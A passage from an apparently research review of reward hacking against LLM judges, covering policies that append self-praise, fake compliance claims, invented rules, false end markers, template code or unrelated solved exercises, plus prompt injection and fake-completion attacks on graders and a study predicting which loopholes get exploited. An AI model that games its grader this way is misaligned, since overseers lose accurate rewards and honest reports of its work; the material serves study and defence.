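Both Llama policies also praised their own work, and other groups have seen self-praise without any invented rules. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a common fault of models trained on creative writing. The model appends a long account of how well its text meets the user's wishes, even when it doesn't.

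They trained Qwen3-32B-Base, mostly on Chinese writing tasks, in two ways. In one run, a conventional reward model read each response and returned a single number. In the other, a judge compared two responses, wrote a critique and scored both. The self-justifications averaged 417 in length in the first run and 58 in the second, against 125 for an ordinary fine-tuned model. Jia and colleagues don't state whether these lengths are in characters, words or tokens. If they measured whole responses in the same unit, self-justification made up 22% of the average response in the first run, 4% in the second and 10% for the fine-tuned model.

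The difference is large, but the type of judge may not be the only cause. The first run used GRPO, while the second used the researchers' own algorithm, which compares every response in a group with one picked at random from the same group and gives a reward of +1 or −1. Some of the first run's responses also became unreadable early in training, yet its model scored highest of all those the researchers tested on WritingBench, a public writing benchmark.

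The printed examples show that the better method reduced the appended commentary but did not eliminate it. The examples come from a second pair of models, fine-tuned before reinforcement learning. When asked for a text message to comfort a friend after a break-up, the model trained with the conventional reward model added a section on the message's metaphors and how well it balanced empathy with respect for boundaries. The other model wrote only the message. But when a user asked for a farewell card for a cat, both models appended notes on their design choices.

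Choosing a grader by its accuracy on fixed examples would have led to the wrong choice here, as with the judges in the first table. The conventional reward model matched human preferences on 64.7% of creative writing pairs and the comparing judge on 57.5%, but the policy trained with the comparing judge wrote less self-praise.

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case from rubric-based training on science questions. They first fine-tuned a policy on answers from a larger model that had seen the rubrics, then trained it against a Qwen3-32B judge that marked each criterion true or false. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the policy's responses for mentioning the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length.

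One task asked for a derivation in statistical physics. In the printed excerpt, the policy states that its answer includes the derivation, is at least 7,000 words long and "meets the rubric criteria". The answer received a perfect score of 1.0. A policy trained by another method wrote out formulas for the same task and scored 0.648.

The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with an added instruction to give no credit for claims alone. The policy's average score over all its responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Only the flagged three quarters were regraded, so those responses lost about 0.57 points each on average. The stricter instruction itself could explain some of that loss, and the researchers did not regrade the unflagged responses to check. But strictness alone seems unlikely to remove more than half of the available score.

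Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that the claims came from the fine-tuning data. They had instructed the larger model to maximise its rubric score, so it may have added assurances to otherwise good answers, and the policy may have learned the assurances more readily than the physics. In a separate run without that instruction, the policy still exploited the judge, this time by writing outlines of answers, which the judge credited as if the content were present.

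Rubrics may invite this kind of text because many criteria require only that something be present. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that judges with a rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without one preferred the original model, and that the gains were concentrated in criteria such as completeness. If a criterion requires a complete derivation, a sentence announcing that the derivation is complete can look like evidence that the response meets it.

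To test how self-praise affects answer quality, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately built a bias toward it into the reward. One judge graded responses normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response praised itself. Ordinary training improved the policy, but training with the bonus left it worse than before training. On health questions, its benchmark score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 with ordinary training and fell to 36.1 with the bonus. On a strict test of instruction following, its score rose from 31.7 to 33.3 with ordinary training and fell to 23.7 with the bonus.

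These runs show how much damage the weakness can do when a judge has it, but not how many judges have it. In the instruction-following run, the policy began exploiting the weakness only at around step 478.

*CARE* (2026), a method that revises rubrics during training, lists "self-evaluation injection" as an example of what its check for reward hacking should look for. It describes this as self-praise added after a valid answer. This is a milder fault than the one in the physics example, where claims replaced the answer, but the judge makes the same mistake in both cases.

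### Code in place of an answer

The last case involves an agent, a language model that acts through software tools. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated smartphone in which an agent reads calendars, sends messages and answers questions. A program compares the agent's actions with those of a correct solution. It requires an exact match for items such as an email's identifier, and passes free text to a judge, which decides whether the agent's wording is equivalent to the correct solution's.

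An agent trained with rewards from this system learned to exploit it on search tasks, where the only action that counts is the final message with the answer. In the printed example, the agent had to name the contact with whom the user had the most calendar events. Its message announced the most common contact but gave nested template code with conditions and counters in place of the name, and the judge passed it.

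The code grew more complex as training went on, and Froger and colleagues conclude that it overwhelmed the judge. They may be right, but the code also looks like a procedure for finding the contact, and the judge might have graded it as if the phone would run it and display the correct name. The judge would then have given credit for a promised answer, much as it did in the physics derivation. Testing the judge on equally long and complex nonsense unrelated to calendars would help distinguish the two explanations.

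The judge had a reference answer here but still accepted a message that contained no answer to compare with it. A reference helps only if the judge finds the policy's answer and checks it against the reference.

The researchers stopped the exploit by adding a "style" check, which was the same for every task. They don't give its wording, but a check on style can reject a message full of code without working out what the code does. They saw no further reward hacking in follow-up experiments. They don't report how long those experiments ran, which matters given how late some of the other tricks appeared. (An earlier paper on the same software, *ARE* (2025), reports the same incident, so this is one observation and not two.)

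The finished verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 recorded attempts, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. But those attempts came from models performing the benchmark, not from a policy trained against the verifier, so these results don't rule out another exploit of the same kind.

### What the added text does to the judge

To grade a response, a judge has to identify the task, follow the text, recognise where the response ends, and assess independently whether it succeeds. Added text can interfere with any of these steps, and the choice of defence depends on which one it affects.

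Invented policies and formatting requirements change the task, so the judge may reason well from a false premise. For example, GPT-4.1 wrote an orderly checklist for the screenshot script, and the trained model's neat copy did meet the items on it. More careful reasoning doesn't help much if the judge starts from the wrong request. Solution appending belongs in this category too if the judge really graded the second problem instead of the first.

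A false end marker is a line announcing that the response is over. It probably served to make the sentences after it look like they came from the user, the developer or another grader. The line itself contains nothing worth rewarding, and in these cases it always appeared with other tricks. Of these tricks, it most resembles prompt injection. The evidence for its effect is thin, and consists mainly of the point where gpt-oss-120b stopped quoting.

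Self-praise and claims of compliance give the judge a verdict it can adopt without evaluating the answer. The evidence is strongest here, because scores dropped when Wang, Shi and colleagues told the judge to ignore such claims. By contrast, the prompt rules of Liu and colleagues failed. A judge told to disregard a claim can check for the derivation and find it missing, whereas one that accepts an invented policy will look for a proper refusal and find it. Prompt rules may therefore work better against supplied verdicts than against changed tasks, although the two experiments used different judges and neither trained a new model against the improved prompt.

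Overloading means giving the judge text it can't follow, in the hope that it will approve. The calendar message is the only case here that might qualify. If overloading was the cause, a length limit or a ban on code would address it, but neither would stop a policy from writing short, clear and false statements about its own work.

Many responses combine several of these effects. In the refused essay, the model changed the task, marked a false ending and gave its own verdict. Training reinforced all three together, whether or not each one helped.

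## Comparison with distractor sentences and prompt injection

Added text also misleads language models outside training, and researchers have studied two forms of it for years. A distractor sentence is irrelevant text in a question or passage that leads a model to a wrong answer. Prompt injection is text in the material a model processes that the model wrongly treats as instructions. Appended content shares features with both. A defence against one may do little against the other, so it matters which one a given case resembles.

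### Distractor sentences in reading tests

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested sixteen published models on SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph. They ended the paragraph with one added sentence that was meant to look like an answer to the question without being one.

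Jia and Liang built these distractor sentences in four steps. First, a program altered the question by swapping nouns and adjectives for their opposites and names and numbers for similar ones. A question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution became one about NBC and foreign distribution. Second, the program chose a fake answer of roughly the right type, such as "Central Park". Third, it combined the fake answer and the altered question into a statement, "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Fourth, crowdworkers corrected the grammar and discarded sentences that contradicted the real answer. Jia and Liang then tried every approved version on each model and kept the one that produced the worst answer.

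The average F1 score, which measures how closely the words of a model's answer match those of the correct one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4 across the sixteen models. Choosing the worst of several versions exaggerates the effect a little, because it also counts ordinary mistakes. But when the researchers added one approved sentence chosen at random, without querying the model, their four main models still scored only 39 to 47. People's scores fell only slightly with the random sentence, from 92.6 to 89.2.

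In 96.6% of the four main models' failures, the wrong answer came from the added sentence, so it is clear which text misled them. The cause of the *ScalePRM* failures is harder to establish, partly because when a judge writes only Yes, its output doesn't show which text led to that answer.

### Irrelevant facts in arithmetic, and newer models

The same weakness appeared in much larger models. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 grade-school arithmetic problems and added one irrelevant sentence to each, such as a character's shoe size, that never changed the correct answer. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, writing out its reasoning, solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved 63.1% when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it was on a different topic.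 It solved every variant of only 6 of the 100 problems, though that is a strict test because each problem had about 40 variants.

Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. A majority vote over 20 sampled solutions raised it more, to 88.1%.

Newer reasoning models are harder to distract on mathematics but can still be distracted on other tasks. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added a random document, a random chat history or a distractor written to look relevant to tasks from 11 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with the document, 62.5 with the chat history and 48.0 with the purpose-written distractor. The average for gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues used as the trusted judge in their experiments, fell from 72.0 to 50.2 with the purpose-written distractor.

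These averages hide how much the effect varies between tasks. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which a few very low scores pull down sharply. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 4 to 7 points on the 2025 AIME with any of the three additions, but the look-alike cut its score from 84 to 33 on questions that require combining facts from several documents.

Two other studies from 2026 also found losses in mathematics. In *DAGGER* (2026), which used problems in Bangla, reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points when the problems contained distractors, and quantities belonging to related people or objects caused the most errors. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) reports that frontier models mostly coped with 13 kinds of change to the text of AIME problems, although Claude refused many of the altered problems. Open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. In the same study,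 models solved several unrelated problems in one context, and open-weight models with 7 to 120 billion parameters became less accurate on the later ones. A judge that reads an appended exercise also has two problems in its context, though it has to grade them rather than solve them.

Tests of irrelevant material on judges have found smaller effects. Most of the safety judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) hardly changed when they received completely irrelevant information. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), burying the source a judge needed among ten irrelevant documents lowered its recall, the share of real errors it caught, by 2 to 5 points. However, *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) found that irrelevant images made the verdicts of vision-language judges unstable, even though the guidelines said to disregard the image. In all three studies, the irrelevant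 material was separate from the text being judged. A policy's appended exercise is part of that text, so the judge has to decide that the exercise doesn't belong before setting it aside.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works because a model can mistake data for instructions, just as a judge can misread where the response begins and ends. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a test of how well a model separates instructions from data. The test places an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input. A model that separates the two well carries out the instruction only when it appears in the instruction part.

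The best-known prompt injections against a grading task came from scientists. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions in their manuscripts, aimed at reviewers who use a language model to read for them. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv. The hidden text was white or microscopic, so people would overlook it but software would read it. Ten manuscripts contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. There were probably more, because researchers could remove the text before posting a paper publicly.

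The effect of injected text depends on what else the model has been told. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in Lin's own trial, the hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for a critical review.

Published success rates against judges vary widely. In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025), a direct command succeeded 30% to 67% of the time, depending on the model, and text refined by an automatic search succeeded 43% to 74% of the time. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were 25 to 30 points more resistant than the open models. *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a success rate of only about 5% for a plain hand-written addition and 23% to 24% for an optimised one. On a paper-review task in *LongPIBench* (2026), every simple attack succeeded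 every time against one model. The studies used different judges, tasks and definitions of success, so an average of these rates would mean little.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, combined a distractor with a prompt injection in an attack that superficially resembles solution appending. They inserted an unrelated problem into one of two responses, along with an instruction to score that response higher if the judge solved the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judging accuracy fell from 85.0% to between 79.9% and 83.4%, depending on the type of problem. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 70.5% to about 1% or less. Guessing would score far better than 1%, so the insertion must either have steered DeepSeek-R1 to the wrong response or stopped it from giving a usable verdict.

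The results provide little evidence about the effect of appended problems themselves. Commands without any problem attached reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy to 2.6%, so the command alone was enough to cause nearly all of the drop. Simple arithmetic could also distract models about as badly as competition mathematics. The problems came without solutions, whereas a policy that appends a problem also supplies a correct solution, which is presumably what the judge rewards.

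The strongest current judges resist simple injections. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) appended a note to the worse response in each of 300 pairs, telling the evaluator that the response had already been verified as correct. All the judges had instructions to ignore claims about grading. The table shows how often adding the note reversed a correct verdict.

| Judge | Correct verdicts reversed |
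|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.3% |
| Fourteen "decision models", which return probabilities without writing any text | 0% to 49% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without reasoning | 77.3% |

Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% with the note present, probably because it treated the note as a sign that something was wrong. The last row is a concern for training, where developers often choose a small judge because it has to read millions of responses. Rahman et al. and Liu et al. trained small judges too.

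Even the low figures come from tests with fixed text, whereas a policy in training keeps changing its text in response to the verdicts. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such feedback helps an attacker. When a model was protected by PISanitizer, a tool that tries to remove injected text before the model reads it, plainly stated injections still succeeded 11% of the time on average. When another language model rewrote each failed injection based on how the defence had responded, the success rate rose to 86%. A judge that passes a test with fixed text may therefore still fail in training.

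### The three compared

| | Distractor sentence | Prompt injection | Appended content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | A researcher, or the author of an ordinary document | Someone who wants to influence the model | The policy |
| What feedback selects it | Often none, though some researchers keep the most harmful version | Often none, though some attackers revise the text until it works | The judge's verdicts, throughout training |
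| Does it instruct the model that reads it? | No | Usually | An appended problem doesn't, but an invented rule does in effect |
| Does it require intent? | No | No, though attackers usually have it | No |
| What the misled model gets wrong | Which information answers the question | Which text has the authority to direct it | Which problem, rule or claim should decide the verdict |

An appended solved problem is more like a distractor sentence than a prompt injection, because it contains no instructions to the judge about what to write. It may be worded as a command, like the matrix exercise in the walking example, but that command is addressed to whoever solves the exercise.

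The comparison is imperfect because distractors usually do the most harm when they resemble the question, as the results of Jia and Liang, Shi and colleagues and Lee and colleagues all suggest, yet the matrix exercise had nothing to do with Aya's walk. One explanation is that distractors do the most harm when they resemble what the model needs to find for its task. A model answering a question needs text that matches the question, while a judge checking a solution may need correct working, which a simple exercise with the right answer closely resembles. If so, appended problems are distractors that affect grading instead of answering.

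Invented policies and formatting requirements are closer to prompt injection. They are made to look like text from someone entitled to set the rules, such as the user or the platform, and the judge then grades by those rules, even if they don't order it to do anything. The false end marker has a direct counterpart in a human-written attack called "fake completion", in which the attacker pretends that the model's task is already finished before giving it another. Both *LongPIBench* and Zhang and colleagues include this attack among their standard injections.

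Self-praise falls between distractor sentences and prompt injection because it makes a claim about the grade but gives no order. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive language in mathematical solutions swayed judges even though it had no bearing on correctness. Subramanian's note to the evaluator is also mostly a claim that the response is correct, followed by a recommendation about how to rate it.

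### Whether protection against injection would carry over

Developers already have methods for training models to ignore commands in their data, but there is good reason to doubt that these methods also protect judges from appended content. They teach a judge to recognise commands, and an appended exercise contains none meant for the judge. The judge could therefore follow its developer's instructions and still grade the wrong problem.

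*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) divides attacks on judges into instruction attacks, which filters can recognise because they are worded as commands, and content attacks, which need a different check. According to *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), defences that separate instructions from data don't work against attacks that contain no instructions.

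Geng and colleagues found that SecAlign++, a fine-tuning method for resisting prompt injection, protected a model much less against false statements than against embedded commands. The model had to answer questions from documents. Commands embedded in the documents succeeded 49% to 100% of the time against the undefended model, depending on the attack, but only 5% to 8% of the time against the fine-tuned one. When the researchers replaced the commands with false statements that supported a wrong answer, these succeeded 81% of the time against the undefended model and 58% of the time against the fine-tuned one, a drop of less than a third.

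This question-answering test used false statements, whereas every step of the appended matrix exercise was true. Geng and colleagues suggest that future defences should verify content, but that would not have caught the exercise. The judge needs to check whether the working answers the problem that was set.

Similarly, the appended note almost never fooled the generative judges that Subramanian tested, but other irrelevant features of the text did change their verdicts. Fake citations changed about 30% of them, and rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone changed between 58% and 91%. Some of the changes due to tone could be reasonable, since a user might prefer a calm answer to an angry one with the same content.

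Rewording a paper can also sway AI peer reviewers, and screening manuscripts for hidden commands would not detect it. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtained more favorable AI-written reviews by rephrasing only the abstract. This worked more than half the time when the original review had recommended rejection. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a similar experiment in which rewriting raised scores by 0.45 points on average, with the science unchanged.

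*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), however, describes an experiment by Thornton in which comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. By contrast, *ALIBI* (2026) reports that false safety claims in comments consistently misled models looking for vulnerabilities. In an experiment described in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), attackers hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities by refining the description that accompanied the code, though blunt descriptions sometimes made the reviewer more suspicious. Feedback may again explain the difference, because the attackers in both successful experiments adapted their text to the model, as a policy does in training.

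None of these experiments appended a solved problem to a failed attempt and gave it to a judge trained against injection, so the main claim remains an inference. Such training might make judges generally wary of text that doesn't belong, as Haiku seemed to be of the note. A strong current judge would probably notice a matrix exercise at the end of a problem about walking. But relying on this would be a mistake with a small judge, or with text that a policy has refined over hundreds of training steps.

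Training on distractors, the obvious alternative, can be just as narrow. Jia and Liang retrained one of their models on paragraphs with added sentences, and its score on the original attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the 34.3 of a model without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. A judge trained only on exercises that follow a failed attempt could learn an equally shallow rule.

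It makes sense to defend against the two kinds of appended content separately. Better separation of instructions from data is a reasonable defense against invented rules and false endings, but it isn't guaranteed to work. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with injection in mind, and the model still accepted the invented policy. An appended exercise calls for either a judge that keeps track of which problem it is grading or a step that removes the exercise before grading.

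### Whether diversion requires a plan

The common description of a policy as "hijacking" its judge is open to a reasonable objection, because hijacking implies a plan, and a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that appends exercises to its answers probably doesn't know that a judge exists.

In a second experiment, Jia and Liang showed that a simple program with no representation of the passage's meaning, or of why the words worked, could choose text that misled the models. The program began with ten random common words. At each position in turn, it tried about 20 other common words and the words of the question, and kept whichever lowered the model's expected score the most. The resulting text was gibberish, but it lowered the average F1 score of the four main models from 75.7 to 6.7, far lower than the grammatical sentences did.

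Reinforcement learning selects text in a similar way, but it uses the policy's random sampling instead of random words and the judge's verdicts instead of the reading model's score. Jia and Liang wanted the reading model to fail and wrote that goal into their program. A developer who trains a policy wants the judge not to fail, but that goal affects the policy only through the rewards.

Text selected using one model's feedback also tends to work mainly on that model. The gibberish that reduced one reading model's score to 4.8 left another at 58.4, whereas the grammatical sentences harmed both about equally. A policy may likewise find a weakness that only its own judge has, which is a reason to compare that judge's verdicts with a different model's. This check doesn't always work, because the policies of Liu and colleagues also tricked judges that weren't used to reward them.

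Intent isn't essential to the definition even when people write the text. Some authors defended their hidden instructions as traps for reviewers who were breaking the rules on AI use. Lin rejects this defence because the instructions consistently favoured the authors, and a trap could have used a neutral request. Lin still classifies the practice "without imputing intent", noting that the near-identical wording suggests some authors had copied it from others.

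Whether a policy has a plan would affect what happens after the grader is repaired. If the policy only repeats what earned a reward, blocking one trick removes the benefit until random sampling turns up another. A policy that could reason about its grader might look for a replacement immediately. The published policy responses don't show which kind of policy wrote them, because either could have written the same exercises and invented rules.

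## Predicting which text a policy will find

Training can only reinforce text that the policy already writes from time to time, and only if the judge accepts it. A developer can measure both rates before training starts. Multiplying them by the number of responses per step gives a pattern's exposure, the number of rewarded instances to expect at each step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

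Here *N* is the number of responses per step, *p* is the share of them that contain the pattern, and *a* is the pattern's false-positive rate, meaning the share of wrong responses with the pattern that the judge accepts.

Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step. One pattern appears in 4% of them, and the judge accepts it 30% of the time, so it earns about 3.1 rewards per step (256 × 0.04 × 0.30). A second pattern appears in only 1% of responses, but the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so it earns about 2.3 rewards per step. The policy should exploit the first pattern sooner because it earns more rewards per step, although a developer who tested only the judge would worry most about the second.

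### Fourteen patterns and seven judges

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested this prediction on a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge compared the policy's answer with a reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward.

Lyu and colleagues studied fourteen patterns, thirteen of them from earlier work on verifiers by Huang and colleagues. The patterns include a lone "{", random characters, the words "Thought process:", a bare claim that the answer is correct, and text that imitates a system message. To measure acceptance, Lyu's team gave each judge one fixed string per pattern on 471 problems. A judge's size did not reliably predict its safety. The smallest judge, xVerify-0.5B-I, accepted no string on more than 0.4% of the problems, while the largest, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted "{"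 on 84.7% of them and almost nothing else.

The policy hardly ever wrote these patterns on its own, so the researchers trained it to. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the shares rotated across three versions of the policy. A judge therefore accepted a given pattern equally often in every version, but the policy wrote it at different rates. If how often the policy initially wrote a pattern made no difference, training should have led all three versions to the same one.

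The researchers did 36 main runs of 300 steps, including three controls without any seeded patterns. For each pattern, they measured the share of test responses that consisted of the pattern, were wrong and got past the judge. They counted the pattern as exploited when this share rose by at least five percentage points and stayed up for two evaluations in a row.

This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 runs and was the one the policy wrote most often in only 2. In 5 runs, it ranked first on neither measure. The 12 runs are weaker evidence than they seem, since they started from only three fine-tuned policies.

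False-positive rates alone are better at predicting whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all than which pattern it will exploit first. In the runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the false-positive rate and 85% for the policy's writing rate. A developer who can test only the judge can learn which patterns are dangerous, but may misjudge which one the policy will exploit first.

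A judge's general accuracy was a misleading guide to whether policies would exploit it. One judge was a fine-tuned version of another and graded the policy's ordinary answers more accurately (97.9% against 93.3%). On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

### Two patterns at a time

Seeding all fourteen patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more contamination than a real data set is likely to contain. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more experiments with only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. These experiments are a more realistic test, since *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that even a trace of hacking examples in fine-tuning data can lead to hacking in later reinforcement learning.

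In each pair, the policy wrote one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more often. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

| Judge | Exploited first | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer: written 2.1%, accepted 61%, exposure 3.3 | Claim that theorems prove the answer: written 0.6%, accepted 90%, exposure 1.4 |
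| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | A lone "{": written 2.5%, accepted 69%, exposure 4.3 | "Thought process:": written 0.7%, accepted 86%, exposure 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | Claim that theorems prove the answer: written 1.4%, accepted 90%, exposure 3.2 | Imitation system message: written 1.9%, accepted 30%, exposure 1.4 |

Exposure named the winner in all six runs, each of which had its own starting policy. The researchers had recorded the predictions before training.

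Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, it began near the step given by 280 divided by the exposure. For the 3.1-reward pattern in the worked example, that is about step 90. By the time exploitation began, policies had typically been rewarded for a few hundred instances of the pattern. In all six two-pattern runs, exploitation began earlier than estimated, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

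### Blocking one pattern

Developers usually patch a weakness when they find it, so Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of them, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy settled on the same other pattern as in the original run. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had originally settled on, and it exploited something else only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

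Exposure correctly predicted the new winner in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate did not predict it in any. In the remaining run, exposure wrongly predicted that the imitation system message would win. The judge accepted this message 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary output, so the policy gained almost nothing by writing the message.

Exposure doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. In three of the four two-pattern runs where the first pattern to spread had the lower false-positive rate, the other pattern began to spread 10, 20 or 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300. The later pattern's exposure before training was at most 1.5, lower than that of any pattern that came first in the main runs.

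Takeovers happen because GRPO compares each response with the average of its group. Early in training, a trick competes with honest attempts, most of which the judge rejects. Once the trick fills most of each group, the average reward rises to the rate at which the judge accepts it, and only a pattern the judge accepts more often can still gain. That rival can take over only if the policy still writes it. In the fourth run the policy had stopped writing the rival, and the original trick remained dominant. A developer who sees one exploit take hold should therefore look next at the patterns with the highest false-positive rates, even if they were too rare to matter at the start.

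### Why hard prompts matter

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it solved five to seven times, some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4 but did not spread.

This is because a response's advantage depends on how the rest of its group did. If the judge accepts only one response in a group of eight, that response's advantage is about +2.5. If the judge accepts six, each has an advantage of only about +0.5. These figures use the sample standard deviation, which makes them slightly smaller than the population standard deviation would. Failed tricks are also penalized more on easy problems. A rejected response has an advantage of about −1.6 when the judge accepts six of the eight, but only −0.35 when it accepts one.

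Early in training, the vulnerable judges in Lyu and colleagues' runs accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted trick was therefore worth about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

These results suggest a correction to exposure. A pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's ordinary responses. If *q* is the rate at which the judge accepts responses before training, the corrected score is

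$$p \times \frac{a - q}{\sqrt{q(1 - q)}}$$

Both scores ranked the winner first in all 18 main and two-pattern runs with exploitation, but they disagree in the worked example. If the judge accepts 22% of ordinary responses, the pattern with 30% acceptance offers little gain, and the corrected score of the pattern with 90% acceptance is about twice as high. The two patterns swap ranks once *q* exceeds 10%. The corrected score has a better theoretical basis, but there is little evidence about which score to trust when they disagree, so a developer should treat both patterns as likely winners.

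Difficulty also had an effect in a case that nobody seeded and that closely resembles solution appending. *PAPO* (2026), a paper on rubric-based training, describes a Qwen2.5-7B policy after 1,000 steps of training on a process reward alone. When the policy got stuck on a hard problem, it switched to an unrelated, much easier one, solved it in a few tidy steps, and confidently gave that answer. On an easier problem, it only padded a correct solution. The comparison used three responses to each of a handful of problems, which is enough to illustrate the pattern but not to measure it. Still, it makes sense that a policy would switch problems when honest work on the original gets no reward.

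### From seeded strings to appended exercises

The product of two rates should apply beyond these fourteen patterns because it follows directly from how GRPO works, but the experiments don't show this for appended content. Solution appending was not among the patterns, and the detectors would have missed it because they treated any response with real mathematical work or a boxed answer as an ordinary attempt. The judges also received only the last boxed answer, or the last 1,000 characters if there was no box. An appended exercise with its own boxed answer would therefore have replaced the policy's real answer and failed the comparison with the reference.

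The seeding is another reason for doubt, because before fine-tuning only 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses matched any of the fourteen patterns. Even if a judge accepted all 19, their combined exposure would be less than 0.03 rewards per step, about 70 times lower than that of any winner in the main runs. Consistent with this, the unseeded controls showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

A low natural rate is less reassuring when the training run is long. The 10,400-step run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero used about 5.3 million responses. At a rate of 19 in 174,760, a policy would write these patterns almost 580 times over such a run, which is within the range of rewards that policies in the experiment collected before exploitation took hold. The comparison is rough because other updates could suppress a pattern between rare successes, and the 19 responses may have been spread over several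 patterns.

Unseeded exploitation does happen, and it depends heavily on chance. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic graders. In one study, five of ten runs with the same judge collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers. A developer who had done only one run could easily have concluded that the judge was safe.

Solution appending may be more common from the start than a lone brace, because base models tend to continue with another problem after finishing one. Its *p* would then be high without any seeding. Nobody has published that rate together with a judge's false-positive rate for appended exercises, so its exposure is unknown.

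### Text that works after any question

The same appended exercise can follow an answer to any question, while an ordinary wrong answer fits only one. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) found in *Wrong the Same Way* that this difference can determine whether training spreads a mistake or removes it.

Their policy was a tiny transformer with about 102,000 parameters, which answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, without changing the checker's overall error rate. They measured the chance that a rewarded response was wrong, which was 12.8% before training.

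When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training cut that chance to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer worked on every problem, the chance rose to an average of 16.0%, but results varied so much between runs that the rise was within the margin of error. The effect was much clearer with GRPO, where the chance fell by about 10 percentage points with the single-problem answers and rose by about 66 with the shared answer.

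This happens because all the problems update the same weights. When the checker accepts a wrong answer on one problem, the policy becomes more likely to give that answer on every problem, and a rejection has the opposite effect. To a first approximation, the updates from other problems favor a wrong answer if the share of problems where the checker accepts it is higher than the policy's average pass rate. More precisely, a problem counts for more if the policy is likely to write the answer there and if its updates strongly affect the other problems. When the researchers gave every problem its own copy of the network, it no longer mattered whether problems shared a wrong answer.

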